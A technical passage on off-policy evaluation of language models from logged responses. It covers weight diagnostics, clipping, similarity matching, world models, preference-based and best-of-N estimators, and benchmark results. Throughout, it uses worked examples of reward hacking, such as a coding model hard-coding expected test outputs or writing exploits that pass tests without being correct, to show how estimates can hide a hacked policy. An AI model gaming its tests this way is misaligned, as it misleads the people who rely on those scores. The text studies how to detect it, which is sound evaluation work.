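Logs that do contain probabilities may contain the wrong ones. Suppose that *top-p* sampling, which drops unlikely tokens, removes 1% of the probability at each step and scales up the rest, but the log stores the probabilities from before the scaling. Each stored probability is then 1% too low, and after 500 tokens the weight is about 150 times too large. Self-normalisation would cancel this error if it were the same for every response, but it varies because top-p sampling removes more probability at some steps than at others.

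Li and colleagues list several other causes:

- The system may have updated the model since it wrote the response. In the asynchronous set-up of Huang and colleagues, one response can even contain tokens from several versions.
- If the log keeps only the text, splitting it into tokens again can produce a different sequence from the one the model wrote, even with the same tokeniser. Storing the token numbers avoids this.
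- If someone filters the records by outcome, for example by deleting conversations with complaints, the log is no longer a sample from the logging policy, and correct token probabilities do not repair it.

The least obvious cause is a mismatch between the software that generates text and the software that computes its probabilities. Companies generate text with programs built for speed, such as vLLM, and often compute probabilities for training with a different program. Both load the same model weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round them differently. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter model, which wrote a sentence beginning "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The two programs agreed closely on most tokens. At "that", however, the generating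 program ranked "that" first, while the scoring program gave 56% to a colon followed by a line break. In a separate training experiment with a smaller model, the average difference was small, but log-probabilities for the most extreme tokens differed by nearly 1.0, which changes the probability ratio by a factor of about 2.7.

The size of the mismatch depends on the number format and the architecture. Li and colleagues found a difference below 0.001 per token, in natural logarithms, when the generating program used the 16-bit format BF16. With an 8-bit format, which takes less compute, the difference was about 0.02 per token, or about 2% in probability. Over long responses it added up to 8.9, which changes a response's weight by a factor of more than 7,000 even though the model is the same.

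In *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, a rounding difference can also change which sub-networks the model selects, and this affects all the later layers. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two programs' probabilities on a trained model of this kind. The second moment of the ratio for a single token was above 20, mostly because of rare tokens on which the programs disagreed sharply. A control model without this routing had no such tail of extreme ratios.

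These discrepancies can matter even when they are small on average. The zero-mismatch study built a generating program whose probabilities matched the training program's exactly, though it ran somewhat slower. A mixture-of-experts model's training reward fell from 0.57 to 0.26 with ordinary software but rose to 0.75 with the matched program. In another experiment, the usual measures of average distance between the old and updated policies barely changed for 700 steps, although the reward had already fallen by half.

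The logging policy's probabilities should be recorded as each token is sampled, after all sampling settings are applied, and never recomputed later. The new model's probabilities should come from the software and settings that users will encounter. To check for errors, an evaluator can score the log with the *old* model as if it were the new one. Every weight should then be 1, and any other value indicates an error in the probabilities.

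### Why the average weight is a necessary second check

The ESS depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, so making every weight in the log ten times smaller would not change it. It can therefore reach its maximum even when the log is missing most of what the new model does.

Suppose the new model answers exactly like the old one 40% of the time, and the other 60% of the time it writes a kind of answer the old model never wrote. Every logged response is then 40% as likely under the new model as under the old one, so every weight is 0.4. Because the weights are equal, the ESS is 100% of the log, even though the log contains nothing about 60% of the new model's answers. You can detect the gap from the *average weight*, which is 0.4 when it should be close to 1.

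The same problem occurs in a milder form when the missing responses are possible but rare. With the two-word choices repeated 500 times, the long-run share implies an ESS of 7 for 1,000 records. A typical log of that size would give an ESS of around 30, because the responses with the largest weights are too rare to appear in it. At 2,000 tokens, a typical log would give an ESS of about 2 and an average weight of about 0.1. An ESS can never be below 1, so a value near 2 shows only that the weights have collapsed. The log could need to be a hundred times larger or a hundred million times larger.

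The sepsis figures are harder to interpret because Pei and colleagues rescaled the weights in their diagnostics to average exactly 1, as self-normalisation does. A reader therefore cannot use the average to check for missing treatments. Capping the ratios also changes both the average and the ESS, so an evaluator should calculate them before any rescaling or capping.

Other measures computed on the old policy's text have the same limitation. In some of Li and colleagues' runs, training collapsed even though a distance measured on the old policy's text showed no warning sign.

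An average weight far from 1 shows that something is wrong with either the coverage or the probabilities, but an average near 1 is weaker evidence that both are sound, because an error that inflates the weights can hide a gap in coverage. Small gaps are also hard to detect. If 1% of the new model's responses do something the old model never did, the average falls to 0.99. Even with an ESS of 500 from a 1,000-record log, the average varies by about 0.03 from one log to the next, so a drop of 0.01 could easily be due to chance.

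## Which methods reduce the variance, and what do they give up?

The simplest way to reduce the variance is to limit the few very large weights that cause most of it. Other methods replace token probabilities with something less variable, such as broad categories of action, similarity in meaning, or a simulation. Each method has to assume something about responses that are not in the log. This matters for reward hacking because exploits are likely to be among those responses.

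### Limiting the weights

*Clipping*, or truncation, replaces every weight above a chosen cap c with c:

V_clip = (1/n) Σ min(wᵢ, c) rᵢ

In the earlier example of a response made of 500 two-word choices, capping the weights at 10 raises the effective sample size of 1,000 records from about seven to about 130. It also lowers the average weight from 1 to 0.62, so the estimate leaves out 38% of what the new model would write. This affects the estimators in the same way as if the log had never contained those responses. Self-normalisation, for example, moves the estimate towards the old model's result.

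This can hide a hack even when the log contains examples of it. Suppose the old model hard-codes the expected test outputs in 0.5% of its programs, and the new model does so in 50%. Hard-coded programs always pass the tests and are always wrong, while 60% of the other programs pass and are correct. A logged hard-coded program then has a weight of 100, and any other logged program about 0.5.

| | Old model | New model | Self-normalised estimate for the new model, cap of 10 |
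|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 60% | 80% | 64% |
| Is correct | 60% | 30% | 55% |

A log of 1,000 programs would contain about five hard-coded ones. Without clipping, the estimate of correctness would typically be off by about 8 percentage points, which is accurate enough to notice a fall of 30 points. With clipping, the estimate would be much more stable but off by 25 points. An analyst can check for this error by recomputing the estimate with different caps. Here it would be 55% with a cap of 10, 40% with a cap of 50 and 30% with a cap of 100. This check would not work if the old model had never hard-coded anything, because the estimate would then be the same at every cap.

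Capping the ratio at each step, as the sepsis study did, can still leave a very large product, since ten ratios of 20 multiply to about ten trillion.

### Estimating the logging policy

Estimating missing probabilities from the logged choices can even reduce the variance. In the two-answer example, nine of the ten records were A and one was B, so the estimated probabilities are 90% and 10%, although the true ones were 80% and 20%. B's weight is then 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and the nine A records also have a total weight of 5. Each answer therefore contributes exactly half, as it would under the new model, even though B appeared less often than expected. With 1,000 records, using the estimated probabilities reduces the typical error from 0.026 to 0.016, which helps explain why Hanna, Niekum and Stone often got better results with estimated probabilities than with the true ones.

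Counting doesn't work for free text, because almost every response is unique. One alternative is to train a classifier to tell the two models' responses apart. If it is trained on equally many responses from each and gives a logged response a 20% chance of coming from the new model, that response's weight is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Xiang and colleagues used such weights to estimate how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to those of other models, from a log of the much weaker Koala-13B. Importance sampling missed the true rate by 41 percentage points. A likely reason is that the classifier could easily tell the two models apart and so gave most logged responses almost no weight.

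The probabilities can be unreliable even when there are few possible actions. In the health-coaching study, the classifier's probabilities for the choice of tool were off by about 16 percentage points on average. If the classifier estimated a 30% probability for a choice whose true probability was 14%, that record would get less than half the weight it should.

Estimating the logging policy does not help evaluate an exploit that the old model never used. The estimated policy can assign the exploit a probability, but the log contains no reward for it.

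### Evaluating broader choices

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* avoids multiplying many ratios together by evaluating only the system's choice of tool and style. Seven students used a health assistant built on the language model Qwen3-235B and rated 280 of its 350 replies. At each turn, the system used one of three tools or none and replied in either a concise or a detailed style, so it had eight possible actions. Each weight is the product of only two ratios. The researchers capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them.

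They compared a policy that always uses a tool, one that never does, and two sets of rules in between. Always using a tool had the highest total score, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 for never using one. But it scored lowest of the four on tool success and engagement, and slightly lower on satisfaction than never using a tool. The total score weights these components differently for users with low and high health literacy, so the ranking depends on the weights.

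The satisfaction estimates are hard to reconcile with the raw ratings. All four policies had estimates about 0.6 standard deviations below average, including the one without tools, even though users had rated replies without tools higher than those with tools (4.38 stars against 4.02). The study also reports that heavy tool use would help some types of user and harm others, but it divides seven students into four groups, so at least one group has only one person.

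The paper acknowledges that its results apply only to individual turns. Its weights don't account for how a different choice of tool changes the rest of the conversation.

Using broader actions also requires the text within each category to be equally good under both policies. That assumption is reasonable here because the same language model writes all the replies, but it fails when a company replaces the model. Suppose an analyst of the coding assistant from the first section records the action as "wrote a program". Both models do this on every task, so every weight is 1, and the effective sample size and average weight both look perfect. The estimate for the new model is then just the old model's result, 60% passing and 55% correct, even though the new model passes on 85% of tasks and is correct on 40%. A category for programs that contain the expected test outputs would separate the hack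 from honest work, but the analyst would have to suspect that particular hack, and the old model would need to have produced some examples of it.

### Matching responses by similarity

OTROPE, the method that Xiang and colleagues propose, needs no token probabilities. It does need fresh responses from the new model, though nobody has to label them. It works as follows:

1. An automated judge scores both the logged responses and the fresh ones.
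2. An embedding model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together.
3. An algorithm gives each logged response a weight so that the weighted log is as close as possible to the fresh responses. It measures closeness by *optimal transport*, the smallest total distance needed to move one set of points onto the other.
4. The estimate is the judge's average score on the fresh responses, plus the weighted average of its errors on the logged ones.

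With g for the human label and ĝ for the judge's score, this is

V = (1/N) Σⱼ ĝ(new responseⱼ) + Σᵢ wᵢ (gᵢ − ĝᵢ)

Without the smoothing that makes the calculation easier, the weight of a logged response is the fraction of fresh responses that have it as their nearest logged response. If 3% of the fresh responses are closest to one logged response, its weight is 0.03. The weights are never negative and always sum to one, so they cannot grow without limit as products of ratios can.

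The researchers tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. They used 1,600 labelled comparisons involving Koala-13B to estimate how often GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo would beat a fixed group of four weaker models. The true rates were 75.5% for GPT-4 and 60.7% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Five small language models, each with at most 14 billion parameters, acted as judges, and a trained network combined their scores.

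| Method | Average error for GPT-4 (percentage points) | Average error for GPT-3.5-Turbo (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with classifier weights | 41.4 | 27.2 |
| Doubly robust with classifier weights | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Judges, corrected by their average error on the log | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| OTROPE | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as the only judge, uncorrected | 15.3 | 22.8 |

On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of model responses with human preferences, the error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet varied a lot between runs, but at 10.3 points it was still lower than the errors of the other methods.

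These encouraging results depend on how much the embeddings are compressed. Compressing them to 64 numbers instead of 128 raised the error for GPT-3.5-Turbo from 1.0 to 7.6 points, about the same as correcting the judges without any matching. The theoretical guarantee is also weak for high-dimensional text. One part of the error bound shrinks with the number of labels n as n^(−1/d), where d is the effective dimension of the embeddings, measured at about 24 on Chatbot Arena. Halving that part would take 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many labels. In practice the error fell much faster. On a RewardBench 2 task, doubling the number of labels from 800 to 1,600 cut the error from 14.4 to 7.1 points.

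The method assumes that the judge makes similar errors on responses with similar embeddings, and that the logged responses cover the region where the new ones lie. A comparison of embedding distances suggested good coverage on Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4's responses were as close to Koala's as they were to each other. But people can easily see the difference in quality between these two models, so the embedding may mostly represent the topic. If so, a real solution and a hard-coded one for the same programming task could be very close together.

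Suppose the unit tests are the judge in the coding example. They overstate the correctness of the old model's programs by 5 points, because 60% pass but only 55% are correct. If the new model's hard-coded programs lie closest to ordinary programs that aren't hard-coded, OTROPE subtracts about 5 points from the new model's pass rate of 85% and estimates that 80% of its programs are correct, when the true figure is 40%.

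If the exploit does look different, the nearest logged response is far away, but the method still uses that response's error. In a simulation that moved the new responses steadily away from the logged ones, OTROPE's average error grew from 0.24 to 6.2. It remained the most accurate method tested, as the error of importance sampling reached 11.5. A large distance at least shows the analyst that the log contains little information about those responses. On RewardBench 2, 94% of the new responses were more than twice as far from the nearest logged response as from the nearest other new response.

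### Simulating the environment

For agents, one can train a *world model*, a program that predicts how the environment responds to an action. The new agent then acts in this simulated environment, and its average predicted reward is the estimate. This method needs no importance weights because the agent chooses its own actions at every step.

ADWM, the world model of Liu and colleagues, compresses each page or message into 64 numbers. A diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, produces the numbers for the next page or message from the history and the agent's latest action. A small network translates these numbers into a form the agent can read, and another predicts the reward. Generating the whole page or message at once keeps one wrong word from leading to more, although errors can still build up from step to step.

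The estimator was trained on 256 to 744 logged runs for each agent configuration, from four environments: question answering with search, science experiments in text, household tasks in text and a simulated web shop. Most tests used five versions of one new agent, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions replaced by random ones. The estimated ranking of these versions was then compared with their ranking from real runs. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.67 and 0.90. Self-normalised importance sampling averaged 0.48 but gave no useful ranking on the household tasks. Some doubly robust estimates were around 10²⁰, for scores that lie between 0 and 1.

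Those baselines had only approximate weights, because the old agent always picked its most likely output and the token probabilities the researchers used were therefore not its real sampling probabilities. The comparison shows little about how well importance sampling would work with a properly recorded log. Five points are also very few for a correlation. For one household agent, the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00, and for another household agent, correlations from single runs ranged from −0.50 to 1.00.

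ADWM's estimated scores were far too high. The second household agent completed 25% of its real tasks, but ADWM estimated 79%. When all of the agent's actions were random, it completed none, and ADWM estimated 78%. ADWM got most of the ranking right, but its estimates made random actions look almost as effective as the agent's own.

The theory also contains an error. Liu and colleagues state that with a perfect model of the logged runs, their formula reproduces the new agent's runs exactly. The formula multiplies the probability of each logged run by the new agent's action probabilities, but it never divides by the old agent's. In the two-answer example, multiplying the old probabilities of 80% and 20% by the new 50% and rescaling gives 80% and 20% again, when the result should be 50% and 50%. In the simulation, the error makes an observation more likely if the new agent would also take the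 actions that usually followed it in the log. A real web shop's pages do not depend on what the agent will do after seeing them. Removing the formula from the method lowered the rank correlation in the web shop from 0.90 to 0.30, so it seems to help in practice for reasons that the proof does not explain.

When no logged agent took an action, a world model's prediction of what follows is a guess. The researchers say their experiments do not cover agents whose behaviour lies entirely outside the log. Their simulator can also miss differences between actions, because it represents each one by an entry in a list of at most 256. For question answering, the list has four entries: search, look up, finish and unknown. If an agent learned to exploit the scoring through the wording of its searches, the simulator would record only that it had searched.

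The predicted reward is also only as good as the logged one. In one logged run from the web shop, the task was to buy a purple men's shirt in size x-small. The agent bought a shirt that came in neither that colour nor that size, and scored 0.73 out of 1. A world model trained on such scores would learn to predict similar scores for similar purchases. A new agent that learned to buy the first roughly suitable item would still score well in an accurate simulation.

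### Using preferences between responses

People often compare two responses instead of scoring each one. Bhargava and colleagues reuse such comparisons to estimate how often a new model's first choice would match a person's. Suppose the log shows responses A and B, and the person preferred B. If the new model gives A a probability of 3% and B a probability of 1%, it would choose B a quarter of the time when limited to these two, so the record scores 0.25. This score needs no importance weight for the choice *within* the pair.

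The estimate still needs a weight for how likely the new model is to produce that pair at all:

V = (1/n) Σₜ [ν(Sₜ|xₜ) / ν₀(Sₜ|xₜ)] × π(preferred response | Sₜ, xₜ)

Here Sₜ is the set of responses shown, and ν and ν₀ are the probabilities that the new and old models produce that set in any order. Ignoring the order reduces the variance. For example, seven possible responses can be ordered in 5,040 ways, but if the person sees all seven, there is only one possible set and its weight is exactly 1. In a synthetic test with seven possible responses, ordinary importance sampling did worst when people ranked all seven. A doubly robust version of the set-based estimator was the most accurate.

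The calculation requires a fixed list of possible responses to each prompt. For language models, Bhargava and colleagues suggest taking the most frequent responses and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one, which gives every other response a probability of zero. If the list comes from the old model, the calculation omits any new exploit, and the rescaling removes the low average weight that would have revealed the omission.

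The quantity they estimate, the chance that a model's first choice beats its own alternatives, is also a weak measure of quality. A model whose answers are all equally flattering could score as well as an honest one. The Chatbot Arena test of OTROPE avoids this problem by comparing every response with answers from the same group of other models. Xiang and colleagues report that other recent work has mostly used off-policy estimators to build training objectives for language models. Coverage matters more in that use, because training can push a model towards responses whose value cannot be estimated from the log.

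## How accurate is off-policy evaluation on real language-model responses?

The main evidence on free text comes from a benchmark that Landesberg and Narayan built from Chatbot Arena prompts. Reweighting one model's responses to rank five models did no better than chance. Scoring fresh responses with a cheap judge ranked 94% of model pairs correctly.

### The Arena benchmark

Landesberg and Narayan took 5,000 opening messages from English conversations and kept the 4,961 for which they could obtain every probability they needed. Five policies answered each prompt:

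- the logging policy, Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B with the instruction to be a helpful assistant
- a copy, which was the same model with the same instruction and a different random seed
- a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, with the same instruction
- a reprompted version of the 70B model, told to imagine parallel universes and pick the response that would most improve the user's life
- an unhelpful version of the 70B model, told to confuse and mislead the user

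GPT-5 graded every response from 0 to 100. These grades were rescaled to between 0 and 1, and each policy's average grade served as its true value. The cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, graded the same responses with the same instructions. Each estimator had GPT-5's grades for only a share of the prompts, from 5% to 100%, and most used them to *calibrate* the judge by estimating what grade GPT-5 would give at each judge score. The weighted estimators reweighted the calibrated scores of the logged responses. The direct method averaged the calibrated scores of the new model's own responses, so it required running the new model.

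The full grid had 13 estimators, five shares of GPT-5 grades, five sample sizes from 500 prompts upwards and 50 random seeds. These are averages over all the settings:

| Estimator | Responses used | Pairs ranked correctly | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised importance sampling | logged | 38% | 0.160 |
| The same with stabilised weights | logged | 47% | 0.025 |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | logged and fresh | 78% | 0.046 |
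| Doubly robust, stabilised weights | logged and fresh | 91% | 0.022 |
| Direct method, uncalibrated judge | fresh | 91% | 0.083 |
| Direct method, calibrated judge | fresh | 92% | 0.022 |
| Direct method, calibrated for response length too | fresh | 94% | 0.026 |

The rankings include all five policies, but the errors leave out the unhelpful one, which was instructed to mislead its users. Four of the ten pairs include that policy, so an estimator that always ranked it last and guessed the other six pairs would get 70% right. The weighted estimators got 38% and 47% right, so they could not reliably identify even the policy instructed to mislead.

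Most of the direct method's advantage comes from the fresh responses, since the judge ranked 91% of pairs correctly even without calibration. One of the ten pairs also favours the direct method unfairly. It compares the logging policy with a copy of itself, so neither is truly better, but the direct method scores the same responses that GPT-5 graded and can pick up chance differences between them. This adds at most about five points to the direct method's advantage.

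Landesberg and Narayan don't explain why the self-normalised estimator did worse than chance. One possibility is that long responses have the most extreme weights, usually close to zero, so the estimate mainly describes prompts that the old model answered briefly. If those prompts are easy, every changed policy would look better than it is.

The weighted estimates had wide 95% intervals, which contained the true value 98% to 99% of the time for the ordinary policies. On a score that adds an interval's width to a penalty for missing the true value, these intervals were at least ten times worse than the direct method's. An analyst who looked at them would still have seen that the log could not separate the models.

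The doubly robust results in this benchmark don't show whether the log could have corrected the judge if the estimator had used GPT-5's actual grades. The logged rewards and the predictions were both calibrated judge scores, one from a calibration fitted to all the available GPT-5 grades and the other from one that held some back. The two are nearly equal, so the correction is small whatever the log contains, and the estimator stays close to the direct method. The results do show that raw weights can turn even these small differences into noise.

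### Why even weights did not help

Landesberg and Narayan expected stabilisation to make the log usable, and by the usual measure it did. The effective sample size rose from almost nothing to nearly the whole log:

| Target policy | ESS with raw weights | ESS with stabilised weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 26.2% | 99.0% |
| Reprompted | 0.6% | 95.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% |

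Stabilisation replaces the weights with a smooth curve that depends only on the judge's score. It fits one curve that rises with the score and one that falls, then combines the two curves and a constant weight of 1 in the proportions that give the least variable estimate. If the variance of the weights is still above 1, it moves them all towards 1.

Suppose 100 logged responses have the same judge score, and one has a weight of 100 while the other 99 have weights near zero. After smoothing, each has a weight of 1, and the ESS rises from 1 to 100. The log still contains only one response like the new model's, and the other 99 now count as much as that one.

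Capping the variance partly guarantees the high ESS. The ESS as a share of the log is 1 / (1 + variance), so a cap of 1 keeps it at 50% or more for any log and any target. After capping, ESS is no longer a useful measure of how much the log contains.

This also explains how the stabilised estimator could have a typical error of only 0.025 and still rank policies at random. When all the weights are close to 1, the estimate is close to the plain average of the log, which is the old model's score. The ordinary policies all scored around 0.75, so repeating the old model's score gives a small error for each but does not help rank them.

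For the unhelpful policy, the weights were too even for the estimate to reach the true score of about 0.48. An ESS of 84.6% means that the weights had a standard deviation of 0.43. A reweighted average can differ from the plain average by at most the product of the standard deviations of the weights and the rewards. Rewards between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.75 have a standard deviation of at most 0.43, so reweighting could have lowered the estimate by at most 0.18, to 0.57.

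### The copy that did not match itself

The copy tested the accuracy of the probabilities, since its ESS should have been 100%. Pei and colleagues got 500 out of 500 on this check in the sepsis study, where a single network supplied both sets of probabilities. Landesberg and Narayan got 26% using probabilities from a commercial host, Fireworks AI. They suspect the shortfall came from differences in tokenisation, rounding, and calls that return slightly different numbers each time. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, an ESS of 26% means that a typical response's weight was wrong by a factor of about three.

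They could not separate the effect of these errors from that of real differences between the models. A rough calculation suggests that the real differences matter more. If errors of the same size affected the larger model's weights independently of everything else, removing them would raise its ESS from 0.7% to about 3%, which is still too low to distinguish policies with similar scores.

The copy can't reveal every error. All five policies sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and Landesberg and Narayan write that the recorded probabilities match the sampling distribution because the sampling used no truncation. That is true only if the host applied the temperature before reporting the probabilities. If it didn't, the error would cancel in the copy's ratio but distort the other policies' weights. The average weight wouldn't reveal the error either, because Landesberg and Narayan rescaled the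 weights to average exactly 1.

### A lower bound on the error

To explain the failure, Landesberg and Narayan derive a minimum for the standard error of an importance-weighted estimate. They first define a region of responses that are typical of the new model. For each of the new model's own responses, they calculate the average surprisal per token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The region contains every response, from either model, that is no more surprising than the 90th percentile. The new model's probability of landing in the region is therefore α = 0.9. The logging policy's probability of landing there is β, and the share of logged responses in the region estimates it. The bound is

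standard error ≥ (σ / √n) × (α / √β) × √(1 + χ²)

The first term is ordinary sampling noise from n records. Here σ is the smallest amount by which a fixed response's score varies anywhere in the region.

The second term is the penalty for having few relevant records. For the larger model, 19% of the log fell in the region, so the average weight there should be 0.9 / 0.19 ≈ 4.7. Even if all the weights in the region were equal, the standard error would be at least 0.9 / √0.19 ≈ 2.1 times the sampling noise.

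The third term measures how unequal the weights are *within* the region. Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies restricted to that region.

The proof splits the variance of the weighted score into two parts, one from noise in the score of a given response and one from differences between responses. It drops the second part, along with everything outside the region, so the real error can be much larger than the lower bound.

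Landesberg and Narayan report the share of the log in the region and the total multiplier on the sampling noise. If that multiplier is the product of the second and third terms, as in the formula, dividing it by the coverage term gives the inequality term:

| Target policy | Share of log in region | Coverage term | Inequality term | Total multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 79.6% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
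| Reprompted | 49.4% | 1.3 | 47 | 60.5 |
| Larger model | 19.0% | 2.1 | 12 | 23.8 |
| Unhelpful | 25.6% | 1.8 | 21 | 37.6 |

A few records holding most of the weight seem to contribute more to the failure than poor coverage does, although Landesberg and Narayan attribute it to coverage instead. In their results, poor coverage of the region at most doubles the minimum error, while unequal weights within the region multiply the error by 12 to 47. Stabilisation hid this inequality without adding any information. The reprompted model has the best coverage of the three changed policies but the largest error multiplier from unequal weights, so which policy is hardest to evaluate depends on the measure.

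They recommend using the log alone only if at least 70% of it falls in the region. This threshold is meant to make about 5,000 prompts enough to detect a difference of two points on the 100-point scale. The coverage term rises gradually as the percentage falls, from 1.08 at 70% to 1.27 at 50%. In the benchmark, any threshold between 50% and 79% would have separated the copy from the other three. The copy should have scored 90% because it is the same model, so the measure has some error.

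The bound is also weaker than claimed. If the response fully determines the score, as when a program either passes its tests or fails, σ is zero and so is the bound. The weighted estimate can still be very poor, because the proof leaves out the differences between responses. The proof applies only to the true weights. Clipping or stabilising the weights can reduce the standard error while adding bias, which is how the stabilised estimator got its small typical error.

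A simulation supports the broader claim that importance sampling would be inaccurate on long responses even with perfect probabilities. Landesberg and Narayan generated sequences from a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and used exact weights. For medium and large policy changes, the share of the log in the region fell from above 80% at 25 tokens to below 1% at 400. The typical error of importance sampling for these changes rose from about 0.02 to about 0.5, while the direct method's error stayed near 0.01. For the smallest change, the share was still above 70% beyond 100 tokens.

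In that simulation, the score depended only on the first token, so an analyst who knew this could have avoided the collapse by using only that token's weight. This method doesn't work when a grader reads the whole response.

### How far the result generalises

GPT-5 is used here in place of human graders. The judge comes from the same company and had the same instructions, so the two may share biases that human graders don't, and the direct method's 94% could be too optimistic. The finding that the weights fail is more secure because the raw ESS figures don't depend on any grader.

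Landesberg and Narayan also distribute software for the method that performed best. In their favour, they report that they had expected the doubly robust estimators to perform best and stabilisation to make importance sampling work, and neither happened.

The errors in the probabilities may be smaller for a company that runs its own models. According to Landesberg and Narayan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not let customers score a given text with their chat models, and Fireworks AI was the only host of open models they found that did so reliably. A developer that recorded its own probabilities would still have low ESS from real differences between models.

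All the weighted results come from single replies to opening messages and use one logging model. The same team ran a second experiment on short programming problems, but it tested the calibrated judge, not the weights, so it can't show whether weighted estimates from logs would be more accurate on code.

Xiang and colleagues provide a partial check, using human preferences instead of GPT-5. Importance sampling did worst in all their main comparisons. They also repeated the Chatbot Arena test with word-frequency vectors rather than neural embeddings. With a trained combination of judges, the doubly robust estimator was off by 2.3 points for GPT-4 and 0.6 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, while importance sampling was off by 44 and 32.

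This is the best result for a doubly robust estimator on real responses in either study, but the weights contributed little to it. Correcting the same judges' scores by their average error on the logged data, without weights, gave estimates that were off by 2.8 and 2.3 points. Because the weights came from a classifier, the experiment doesn't test whether weights computed from accurate token probabilities would do better.

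### When a log can be enough

For the copy, the two policies were almost identical, and the ESS was about 1,300 responses even with faulty probabilities. That is enough for a fairly precise average. Few people need to evaluate a copy, but a very small update might produce a model almost as similar to the original.

The collapsed weights in the sepsis study showed that restricting the output helps only if the two policies also make similar choices. Extreme weights were rare in the health-coaching study, but nobody ran its alternative policies on users, so the accuracy of its estimates is unknown.

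A more promising case is *best-of-N* sampling, in which the old model writes N responses to a prompt and a scoring model picks the one it rates highest. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, show that the importance weight then depends only on how a response ranks among the old model's other responses to the same prompt. Let u be the fraction of those that score lower. A response wins if the other N − 1 draws all score below it, which has probability u^(N−1), and it could have been any of the N draws. Without ties, its weight is

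w = N × u^(N−1)

The weight never exceeds N, however long the response is. An analyst can estimate u without token probabilities by sampling more responses from the old model and scoring them. The average of w² is N² / (2N − 1), so the ESS is 44% of the log's size for N = 4 and 12% for N = 16.

Schweisthal and colleagues combined these weights with a reward model in a doubly robust estimator and report accurate estimates on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their test includes a simple form of reward hacking. As N grew, the scoring model's rating of the chosen answer kept rising, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. By the definition used here, a policy with N above that peak is hacked compared with the policy at the peak. A log that records whether each answer was correct can be used to detect the fall, because best-of-N returns only responses that the old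 model could have written.

The log becomes less informative as selection gets stronger. At N = 256, the effective sample size (ESS) is 0.8% of the log, so 4,000 logged answers provide about as much information as 31 fresh ones.

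## What must a log contain for a hacked policy to show?

To detect a hacked policy from a log, an analyst needs records of the exploit and a true reward on those records. The best-of-N test on GSM8K had both. If either is missing, a hacked policy can look like an improvement.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a model can respond to a programming task with a correct program, a wrong program, or an exploit that passes the tests without solving the task. The proxy reward is 1 if the program passes the tests, and the true reward is 1 if it is correct.

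| | Old model | New model | Importance weight | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploit | 0.01 | 0.70 | 70 | 1 | 0 |

The average proxy reward rises from 0.61 to 0.90 while the average true reward falls from 0.60 to 0.20, so the new model is a hacked policy.

If the log holds only the proxy reward, more data makes the analyst more certain of an improvement. Importance sampling converges on 0.60 × 0.33 + 0.01 × 70 = 0.90, the new model's proxy value. A log of a million programs would contain about 10,000 exploits, but each would have the same reward as a correct program. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* gives an example from a trained model. Its hacked policy solved more games than the model it started from, but scored lower when speed was also rewarded.

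With true rewards in the log, the same calculation converges on 0.20. Reviewers can estimate this value by grading only a sample of the records. In a log of 10,000 programs, about 100 are exploits, and they carry 70% of the total weight. A reviewer who reads 20 programs chosen uniformly at random has an 82% chance of seeing no exploits. If the reviewer instead picks programs with probability proportional to their weights, about 14 of the 20 will be exploits.

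### When the log misses the exploit

A log of 100 programs has a 0.99^100, or 37%, chance of containing no exploit. Suppose it contains none, and has 60 correct programs and 40 wrong ones. The table compares this log with another in which one of the 40 wrong programs is an exploit.

| | No exploit in the log | One exploit in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised estimate, proxy reward | 0.66 | 0.90 |
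| Self-normalised estimate, true reward | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| ESS | 98 | 2 |
| Average weight | 1/100 × 30.3 = 0.30 | 1.00 |

When the log contains no exploit, the new model looks slightly better than the old one on both rewards, and only the average weight shows that the log has a gap. The log with one exploit gives the right answer on both rewards, but its ESS is 2. An analyst who accepted only logs with a high ESS would therefore choose the misleading one.

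The figure of 0.66 is close to the value of the new model with the exploit forbidden, which would write correct programs 0.20 / 0.30 = 67% of the time. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) considers restricting policies this way on purpose, which makes the estimate valid for the restricted policy. But the company plans to release the unrestricted model. *DOLCE* (2025) raises the same issue about methods that replace the target policy with one the log covers.

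The proxy and true rewards are equal on every record in that log, so any estimator that uses only the logged data would return the same number for both. The estimates can show the proxy reward rising while the true reward falls only if the log contains at least one record on which the two rewards differ.

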